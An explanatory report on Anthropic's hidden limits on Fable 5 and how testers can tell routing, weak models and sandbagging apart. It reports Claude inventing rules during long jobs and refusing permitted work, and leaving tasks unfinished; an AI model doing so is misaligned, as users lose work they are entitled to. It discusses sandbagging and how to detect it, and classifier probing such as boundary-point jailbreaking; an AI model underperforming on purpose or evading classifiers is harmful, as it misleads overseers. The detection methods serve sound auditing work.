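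Several news outlets confused the hidden limits on Fable 5 with a switch to another model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* gave a similar description. A developer who believed them might have searched the logs for another model's name, found none, and wrongly concluded that Fable 5 had answered without any limits.

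### Protest and reversal

The backlash began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to be underhandedly cut off from the best models for his work. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile".

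Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis complaining that Fable would secretly get worse at interesting machine learning work, and that the model's filters were already catching the firm's own research on running models on graphics chips. These claims are hard to reconcile because the secret limits showed no notice. Any notice the firm saw must have come from a different safeguard, and if it saw only weak answers, it couldn't know that the limits had caused them.

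On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it wrote. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its fuller statement. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, as in cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

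The new system soon switched one reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* to Opus 4.8, after the reader asked Fable to check and repair some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader commented that the work was good and that they would have missed the switch without the notice. The request looks harmless, so the switch was probably a false positive, but the user could see it and report it.

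By October the restricted tasks on Fable included distributed training systems, chip design for machine learning, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic applies similar classifiers to Opus 5.5, which falls back to Opus 5. Opus 5 has no fallback for AI development.

### The argument for silence

Anthropic's reasons were better than much of the reaction suggested. They start from the premise that a notice teaches people how to get around a classifier. Someone who sees the notice can keep rewording the request until it stops appearing, and software can do this thousands of times. The UK AI Security Institute has published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which keeps adjusting prompts according to whether the classifier flags them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the method can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's own classifiers.

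Hidden limits give an attacker much less information. For example, limits might cut Fable's success rate on a programming task from 80% to 60%. If a notice appeared whenever the limits applied, the attacker could tell from one attempt whether a new wording avoided them. Without a notice, the attacker would have to grade about 80 answers to each of two wordings to have a good chance of telling which one triggers the limits.

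Anthropic concluded from this that a visible classifier must flag a wider range of requests than a hidden one. If users can see when a narrow classifier flags a request, they can find ways around it, so the provider has to widen it and catch more harmless requests. Anthropic said that hiding the classifier let it keep the classifier narrow and release Fable quickly with very few false positives. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the system card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that this was Anthropic's real reasoning. He writes that, judged only by the answers people got, not telling users was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements.

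The argument also depends on the affected group being small and having a weak claim to full service. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted to stop the people most willing to break those terms. Mint reports that the company also cited national security and the risk that foreign adversaries would overtake the United States in chips and language models. If all this is right, hidden limits weaken the answers to a few hundredths of a percent of requests, many from people breaking the rules, and spare everyone else a clumsy filter.

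### Where the argument fails

The premise about probing is the strongest, but it would justify far more secrecy than Anthropic wanted. If hidden limits protect better than visible ones, they seem more necessary for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for AI development, yet Anthropic used visible fallbacks for those two areas. Judging by its own explanation, Anthropic seems to have hidden the limits on AI development mainly so that it could release the model before a robust visible classifier was ready.

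Companies can also discourage probing without secrecy. Anthropic now charges for blocked requests about AI development, as it does in biology, which makes thousands of attempts expensive. It's also not clear that secrecy would have stopped a well-funded laboratory. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours. Another doubted it, because someone who has never seen the model at full strength may not recognize the weaker version.

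Concern about a rise in false positives was fair in June, when Anthropic warned that users might see more of them. By September, the company counted AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It hasn't published the rates, so this shows only that a visible classifier for AI development can do well compared with Anthropic's other classifiers.

The small size of the group is the weakest part of the argument, because it leaves out people whose answers didn't get worse but who had to wonder whether they had. Suppose Fable fails at 20% of tasks at full strength and at 40% under the limits. The limits would then be active in 46% of failures on a topic where they apply to 30% of requests, but in only 2% on a neighboring topic where they apply to 1%. People working on the second topic would have almost no reason to blame the limits for a bad answer, but they can't know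 that the limits rarely apply to their topic.

Mowshowitz makes the same point with different numbers. He argues that limits that touch 0.03% of requests but make people worry about 3% of them are much worse than a visible drop in quality on 0.3%. Something like this happened among safety researchers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking friends in the field whether their work would trigger the limits. Almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable at all.

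### What secrecy costs the user

A user who gets a refusal loses a few minutes and can then try another model, but an engineer who gets a weaker plan for a training run may follow it and pay for weeks of wasted computing. The critics who called this "sabotage" went further than the card, which described less effective help, not deliberate errors. But the engineer's loss depends on how bad the plan is and how long the problem goes unnoticed, whatever Anthropic intended.

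Secrecy also removes the usual way of correcting a classifier. Anthropic asks users to report requests that it blocked by mistake and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but users can't report mistakes they don't know about. The limits could also have spread to other subjects while users noticed only that Fable seemed to be getting worse.

Hidden limits also make benchmark results harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable's attempts had triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8, which explains at least part of the difference. If the limits were hidden, an outside tester would see the lower score without a count of affected attempts to explain it. This would matter most for tests of AI research ability, which many people watch for early signs that AI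 is speeding up its own development. A tester with access only to the public model could underestimate what Anthropic's staff can do with the unrestricted one.

The provider's commercial interest also matters. Anthropic competes with other companies that develop frontier language models, and it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. In the card, Anthropic gave safety as the reason for the limits and may well have been sincere, but a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals could have written the same policy. Customers can at least find out roughly where a visible restriction begins and argue about whether safety explains it.

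In partial defense, Mowshowitz notes that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects or handle them cautiously, and that users can't see this either, so users never had complete openness. This is true, but that training shapes a model that everyone gets and can test. Fable's limits applied only to certain requests, so a tester could learn little from one question about how the next would be handled.

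### The objection to the restriction itself

Anthropic's reversal dealt with the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Some critics had objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to limit the model but asked why it hadn't used an open classifier for AI research. After Anthropic did so, he praised the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. Mowshowitz thinks the restriction is legitimate, even if part of the motive is competitive, and that only the silence was unacceptable. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

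Telling users about the limits doesn't satisfy other critics. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic allows itself to use its best model for frontier research while restricting others, so the frontier still advances and the imbalance of power grows. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would suffer whenever it involved AI development. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect thought Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

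Anthropic answers that Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, but admits it is unsure how severe this risk is. The restriction makes most sense if those developers would be less careful and losing Fable would noticeably slow them down. They can still use Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks from real projects, compared with 80% for Fable. That is a considerable handicap, though the test covers general programming rather than AI development specifically.

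The restriction also affects people who aren't competitors. The classifier sorts requests by topic, and a safety researcher trying to train a model more safely may need the same distributed training code as a rival company. Anthropic's consumer terms don't clearly distinguish competitors from other users either. They prohibit the development of competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence", which, read literally, could cover a student's project.

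A reasonable person could support the restriction and still object to hiding it. The secrecy was hard to defend even on Anthropic's own assumptions, because it alarmed many more people than the restriction limited. Whether the restriction itself is justified is harder to judge, and depends largely on whether Anthropic is right about the other developers.

### Limits that come from training

A notice is possible only when something changes between requests. In November 2026 Anthropic described a different kind of limit. It had changed the training of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to hold back certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic wrote that this shouldn't hinder ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional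 machine learning research.

When a limit comes from training, no classifier has to flag the request and no other model takes over, so the provider has no event to announce and can only describe the limit in general terms. Any resulting weakness on the subject is a model gap rather than a routing gap.

Later that month, Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude to sabotage users' work. Edwin Arbus, a company representative, said on 28 November that complaints about unfinished tasks might come from excessive caution. During long jobs, Claude sometimes made up rules for itself and followed them so strictly that it refused to do things it was allowed to do. Anthropic had seen this in its own work, and in models without the new training, such as Opus 5.5.

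Anthropic's tests support the complaints about unfinished work. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work undone in 6–13% of the medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. These figures don't show why the model stopped. Arbus asked users with unfinished tasks to send their session identifiers so that Anthropic could investigate. In the same statement, he called June's hidden limits a mistake.

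## How to tell a routing effect from a weak model or deliberate underperformance

A bad answer looks much the same whatever caused it. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot several hundred questions, and it answers 80% of the history questions correctly but only 62% of the chemistry questions. The model may be weak at chemistry. It may also be deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The provider may restrict the topic, a router may mistake hard chemistry questions for easy ones, or a server fault may have hit the chemistry questions by chance.

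A tester can separate most of these explanations by asking, in order, which model answered, whether the content of the questions caused the switch, and whether anyone intended it. A tester who starts with intent may accuse a model of sandbagging when a different model wrote the answers.

### What each explanation predicts

The table adds a sixth explanation, a restriction on the tester's whole account. In a fixed-model interface, such as most providers' APIs, the tester, not a router, chooses the model.

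| Explanation | Model that answers | Same questions through a fixed-model interface | Changes in topic, wording or length | Other accounts, sessions and days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is weak on the topic | The chosen one | Equally bad | Bad however the tester words the question | No difference |
| The model holds back | The chosen one | Usually equally bad | May improve if the question looks less like a test | Little difference |
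| The provider restricts the topic | A fallback model, or the chosen one with hidden limits | Often equally bad | Topic matters most | Better for verified users |
| A router misjudges the topic | Varies from question to question | Better | Wording, length or "think hard" may matter | Similar for accounts on the same plan |
| A server fault | Often the chosen one | Depends on which servers it uses | No consistent effect | Varies by session, ends after a repair |
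| The account is restricted | A weaker one on every topic | Better, if the restriction covers only the product | No effect | Varies by account |

These are typical patterns, and two causes can operate at once.

### Reading the model's name

The quickest test is to look for the model's name in the metadata, the information a server sends with an answer. Developers often get it in the API response. Users of a web chat can sometimes find it by exporting their data or recording the browser's network traffic. A log of such metadata revealed the February 2026 switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2.

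But model labels can contradict each other. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, LyraHalewick reported selecting GPT-5.5 Thinking but finding GPT-5.4 Thinking in the exported data for every message. Another user in the thread saw the same message labeled GPT-5.5 in the Android app and GPT-5.4 in the browser, so at least one label was wrong. Both users later said the problem had gone away, and nobody in the thread explained it.

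That second user also asked the model for its name in at least 20 messages, and it always gave the name of the selected model, even when the browser showed a different one. These answers don't prove which model replied, because a product's hidden instructions may tell the model what to call itself. Phoebe2, in *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. GPT-5.6 had begun to call itself GPT-5.5 Thinking and to give the end of its training data as August or December 2025 instead of February 2026. August and December can't both be right for one model, so there is reason to distrust its other statements about itself.

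Even a correct model name doesn't rule out several explanations for a poor answer. The name wouldn't have revealed the Sonnet 4 fault, in which the right model ran on the wrong servers, or the hidden limits on Fable 5. When one model handles every level of reasoning, its name also stays the same no matter how little reasoning it does. A tester should therefore record the reasoning setting and response time as well.

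### The same questions through a fixed model

When the metadata is missing or doubtful, the tester can give the same questions to the product and to the model it supposedly uses. These invented scores continue the chemistry example.

| | History | Chemistry | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 80% | 62% | 18 |
| Named model through the API | 82% | 78% | 4 |

The named model scores 4 points lower on chemistry than on history, while the product scores 18 points lower. The additional 14 points arise somewhere in the product, and routing is a likely cause. The history questions serve as a control because the product may do slightly worse on everything, for example because of its hidden instructions. A tester who compared only the chemistry scores would attribute a 16-point drop to routing, although the history scores also drop by 2 points.

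The comparison can't prove that routing caused the remaining 14 points, because the product's instructions could make the same model more cautious about chemistry. If chemistry scored 62% through both the product and the API, the tester could rule out the product's router as the cause but not a restriction on the topic, since safety classifiers often check API requests too.

Holding the model fixed also takes some care. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two different versions starting on 6 August. Ordinary ChatGPT chats used a new version, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. Anyone who compared a chat with Codex later that month was comparing different models with the same name.

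Gateways can also affect which model or host answers a request. Vercel, which runs a gateway, notes that "gpt-5.6" is an alias that OpenAI directs to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a customer's own routing rules can rewrite the name of the requested model. OpenRouter's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists several hosts for the model, and OpenRouter chooses among them by price or speed. It is safer to query the provider directly, name a dated version if there is one, and use the same reasoning setting as in the product.

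### Do both sets of answers come from one model?

Statistical tests can compare the text of answers without grading them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the API under test. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same probability distribution.

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying what a provider runs, describes how they measure the difference. They count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token, and average this similarity within each set and between the sets. The squared distance is

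D² = (similarity within set 1) + (similarity within set 2) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

If two answers from the same set match at 30% of positions on average, and answers from different sets match at 20%, D² is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. If one model wrote everything, the average match within each set and between the sets should be about equal, and D² close to zero. To check whether 0.2 could be due to chance, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often D² is at least 0.2.

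This test needs only text, but a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, which *DiFR* also describes, needs the trusted model's probabilities. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the trusted model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among the copy's answers. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across prompts. If the API's answers keep ranking near one end, another model or another setting probably produced them.

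Partial switching is much harder to detect. If a provider replaces a share s of the answers at random, D² shrinks to s² times its full value, so replacing 16% of them reduces it from 0.2 to about 0.005. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem for models whose weights are public. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely it was to write each text the API returned. An honest provider may have chosen a different temperature (how random the choice of words is) or added a system prompt without documenting it. Either could look like a substitution if the tester compares the texts with only one reference setup.

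*API-TAIL* assumes that the provider replaces each answer independently and with the same probability. A router that reacts to content breaks this assumption. If it replaced half the answers on chemistry and none on other subjects, an audit with 2% chemistry prompts would contain only 1% replaced answers. The tester should run the test on chemistry prompts alone and then repeat it on history prompts.

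*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often one such audit raised a flag after different changes to the source of the answers. In each case, every answer came from the changed source.

| What had changed | Share of audits that raised a flag | Estimated share of replaced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 8% | 4% |
| Temperature, a lot | 30% | 11% |
| Temperature set to zero | 60% | 30% |
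| Reasoning effort, between minimal and high | 61% | 14% |
| A different model | 78% | 53% |

The audit missed more than a fifth of complete substitutions and, on average, estimated that only about half of the answers had been replaced. It flagged changes in reasoning effort almost as often as complete substitutions. The estimated shares separate the two cases better, but a tester who sees only a flag can't tell whether a product has switched models or lowered the same model's reasoning effort.

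*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers two other ways a provider could deceive users. It could send only the benchmark questions it recognizes to the advertised model, or it could randomly mix answers from the advertised model and a substitute. An honest router could produce the first pattern by accident because benchmark questions have recognizable formats, so questions in the style of ordinary users are better for an audit. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on the style or behavior of the answers are often not very robust.

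A significant result also shows only that the answers differ, not that a router caused the difference. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which compares a model's answers at two points in time, lists fine-tuning, weight compression and a new system prompt among the changes an API model can undergo. Any of these can alter its answers without a router. Such tests don't measure quality either, since two models can word equally good answers differently. To identify a replacement model, the tester also has to collect answers from the suspected model and check whether they match the API's.

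### Changing only the topic, wording or length

Once a tester knows that the model changes, they can try to find out why by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. One prompt might ask how many yeast cells a baker has after six hours if the number doubles every 90 minutes, and the other might ask the same about virus particles in a laboratory. The answer to both is 16 times the starting number, so a switch on the second question alone suggests that the subject caused it. The tester can check the effect of length by adding a few irrelevant sentences to the yeast question, and the effect of wording by rewriting it in dialect or adding "think hard about this".

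If the metadata includes the model's name, a few dozen pairs may be enough. Suppose the virus version alone causes a switch in 8 of 40 pairs, the yeast version alone never does, and both versions get the same model in the other 32 pairs. If the subject made no difference, each of the eight switches would have been equally likely to occur on either version, and the chance of all eight occurring on the same version would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. Koul used this kind of paired test to show that a length-based router treated dialect and standard English differently.

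A tester who doesn't know which model answered has only the scores, and these can fall between two versions of a question even when the same model answers both, as Claude Opus's did in Koul's dialect test. The tester therefore also has to give both versions to a fixed model and subtract its score difference from that of the system being tested.

Each prompt should start a new conversation, because routers and classifiers may react to earlier messages. The tester should send the two versions in random order. If all the yeast questions went out on Monday and all the virus questions on Tuesday, a fault that began overnight would look like a reaction to viruses.

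Paired prompts show what a router or classifier reacts to, but not why its developers built it that way. They can also miss a trigger that requires several features together, such as the mention of a virus and a request for laboratory instructions.

### Repeating the test on other accounts and days

Repeating the same prompts across accounts, sessions and dates shows whether something other than the questions affects the answers. If two accounts on the same plan get different models for the same prompts, the account affects the routing. Differences between sessions on one account suggest sticky routing, and a sudden change on a particular date suggests a fault, a repair or a new release.

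None of these patterns identifies a single cause. Companies often try a new feature on a random group of users, so two accounts can differ even if neither is restricted. Accounts also differ in location, payment method and history, and the tester may not know which of these the provider uses.

A large test can cause the very drop in quality it is meant to detect. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert* lists sudden spikes in activity, logins from unexpected locations and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions as triggers, and warns that these alerts may affect access to features. Sending thousands of questions from several computers could match that description. A tester who sent the chemistry questions last might then wrongly conclude that the product is bad at chemistry. Random order also guards against this, because a restriction that began halfway through would affect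 both subjects.

### How many questions a test needs

In the Sonnet 4 fault, Anthropic sent 16% of requests to the wrong servers in the worst hour. Suppose those servers scored 60% and the right ones 80%. The average would fall by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points, to 76.8%. A tester comparing the faulty system with a working one needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions for each. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 0.80 and 0.768. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size (its power). The result is 7.84 × 0.338 / 0.001024, or about 2,600 questions per group.

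The number rises steeply as the misrouted share falls, because the difference between the averages appears squared in the denominator. In the table, the loss stays at 20 points and only the misrouted share changes.

| Share of requests that reach the worse model or server | Fall in the average, in points | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 80 |
| 16% | 3.2 | 2,600 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 70,000 |
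| 0.8% | 0.16 | 980,000 |

A few hundred questions are therefore enough to detect a restriction that covers a whole topic, but far too few to detect a fault that affects one request in a hundred. Detection is much easier if the metadata reveals the switch. If each request independently has a 16% chance of being misrouted, there is a 97% chance that the metadata for at least one of 20 answers will name the wrong model.

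The formula assumes that every question has its own independent chance of reaching the wrong server, and sticky routing breaks this assumption. If a session stays on one server, a tester who asks 50 questions in it learns a lot about that server but little about how many sessions are on bad ones. A tester who asks 2,600 questions in only ten such sessions has a 17% chance (0.84¹⁰) of never reaching a wrong server. Every score would then look normal, and asking more questions in those sessions would not change that.

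Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of questions per session and c is the correlation between the results of two questions in the same session. Here c is the variance between sessions divided by the total variance:

c = (0.16 × 0.84 × 0.20²) / (0.768 × 0.232) ≈ 0.03

With 50 questions per session, a correlation of 0.03 between answers in the same session multiplies the variance by 1 + 49 × 0.03, or about 2.5. Only the faulty system has this extra variance, so the tester needs about 4,600 questions per group instead of 2,600. With 100 questions per session, the tester needs about 6,700. Asking one question per session reduces this to 2,600, but only if each new session can reach a different server. If the provider assigns servers by user, the tester needs more accounts.

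Using the same questions in both groups can reduce the number needed, because the tester can compare the results question by question. Suppose the working system alone answers 8.1% of the questions correctly and the faulty one alone answers 4.9% correctly, again a difference of 3.2 points. About 1,000 questions in each group would then be enough without sticky routing.

Testing whether quality drops more on one topic than another takes more questions, because the tester has to compare the product with a fixed model on both topics. This gives four averages, each with its own error. If scores drop by 3.2 points in chemistry and not at all in the other topic, detecting the difference takes about 5,000 independent questions for each average, or 20,000 in total.

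### ChatGPT users who chose GPT-5.6 and got GPT-5.5-mini

In the summer of 2026, paying ChatGPT users began reporting that they had selected a version of GPT-5.6 but received answers from GPT-5.5-mini. *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes complaints going back to 10 July. Users who recorded their network traffic found two model names with each answer, "gpt-5-6-pro" for the one they had selected and "gpt-5-5-mini" for the "resolved" one. In late August, users of the Thinking setting reported the same thing. One of them, in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, described a request from 23 August for GPT-5.6 Thinking with extended effort, and saw no notice of a usage limit or a fallback.

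These are user reports, but several people independently found the same unexpected name, which makes a real switch likely. OpenAI hasn't publicly documented what "resolved" means, and one subscriber asked the company to confirm that GPT-5.5-mini had processed the requests. In *August 26 Update*, another user wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged a fault that moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking messages to GPT-5.5-mini, and had said it was fixed. The 3% figure is secondhand.

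The evidence from answer quality is much weaker. One subscriber gave the same difficult prompt to each of ChatGPT's five settings and had the answers ranked blind. Pro came last, below Instant. With one answer per setting, Pro would have come last one time in five even if all five were equally good. The subscriber acknowledged that quality alone couldn't identify the model.

The reports give little reason to think the questions' content caused the switch. *Issue*, a thread by a Plus subscriber, reports that starting a new chat, logging in again and clearing cookies made no difference. One Pro user had the problem on three of their own accounts but could use the Pro model for five days through a friend's account on the same device. This suggests the cause was tied to the account, although nobody seems to have sent identical prompts from both accounts or tested pairs of topics.

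At least one user also saw a warning about suspicious activity. This person had been using a VPN, which can make someone seem to log in from another country. Another user, who mentioned no such warning, had tried connecting through Singapore, Japan and the United States while looking for a solution. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues*, a help page from July, already warned that logins from unknown locations "may prompt a temporary downgrade". The user with the VPN turned it off and still got GPT-5.5-mini, perhaps because the restriction takes time to lift or had another cause.

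A fault that moved 3% of messages at random would have given someone who sent 50 messages a 78% chance of at least one switch. But almost nobody would have got GPT-5.5-mini every time for days, as some users reported. Either the fault kept affecting the same accounts, or OpenAI had restricted those accounts for another reason. There may have been both a fault and account restrictions that month.

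A closing message in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, evidently from OpenAI's staff, supports the second explanation for at least some users. According to the message, "account activity" could temporarily limit access to models even for paying subscribers, and OpenAI couldn't give details of its checks. The message also said that OpenAI was working to improve the behavior, but that the limits would not stop completely.

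The message doesn't explain the missing notices. According to OpenAI's help page, users may get a notification or see a disabled option, yet one user in the thread still saw "5.6 Sol used" on messages that GPT-5.5-mini had apparently written. Some users suspected, without evidence, that OpenAI was saving computing power for new models. In a later version of the page, *Troubleshooting model feature access*, OpenAI added models at full capacity to the list of causes, with a message to try another model.

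Someone who had tested chemistry on a restricted account and history on a friend's unrestricted one would have found a large gap between the subjects, and the metadata would have shown that different models had answered. They would still have been wrong to conclude that ChatGPT moved chemistry questions to a weaker model.

### Did anyone intend it?

Outsiders can measure which model answers and what changes it, but they usually need information from the provider to establish intent. The best evidence of intent is a published rule that matches the measured pattern. If a company lists virology as a restricted topic and virology questions go to the fallback model, the company probably intended that. A harmless question about yeast that also goes to the fallback model is harder to classify, because the company intended the restriction but not that switch.

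When there is no published rule, two further comparisons help show whether a safety restriction applied or the router misestimated the question's difficulty. Adding "think hard about this" may make a difficulty router use the stronger model, but it shouldn't lift a safety restriction. Verification should lift a restriction for approved users, but it shouldn't improve a router's estimate of difficulty.

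Faults usually have a start and an end, so dated records are valuable. But to an outsider, a repair looks the same as an unannounced change of policy. The Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 faults are well established largely because Anthropic and Altman confirmed them.

Testers should check for sandbagging last, after confirming that the named model is answering at the expected reasoning setting and does equally badly through a fixed-model interface. One approach is to vary what the prompt suggests about the purpose of the questions. A model that is weak at chemistry should score about the same whether the prompt describes an exam or a student's homework, while one that holds back during exams may do better on the homework. This experiment can mislead in a product with a router. If a prompt stresses how much the answer matters, the router could switch to a reasoning model, and the improvement would look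 like hidden ability.

A tester with access to the weights can also train the model briefly on a few chemistry problems. This is far too little training to teach it the subject, so if its score jumps, it probably had the ability already, although the training may only have taught it the expected answer format. If the score doesn't improve, the model may be weak or may still be underperforming deliberately.

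An outside tester who finds convincing signs of hidden ability can report that the model performs below its ability on a topic, but needs the provider's records to tell whether the company or the model was responsible. For example, Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 in June 2026 would have looked from outside like sandbagging by the model.
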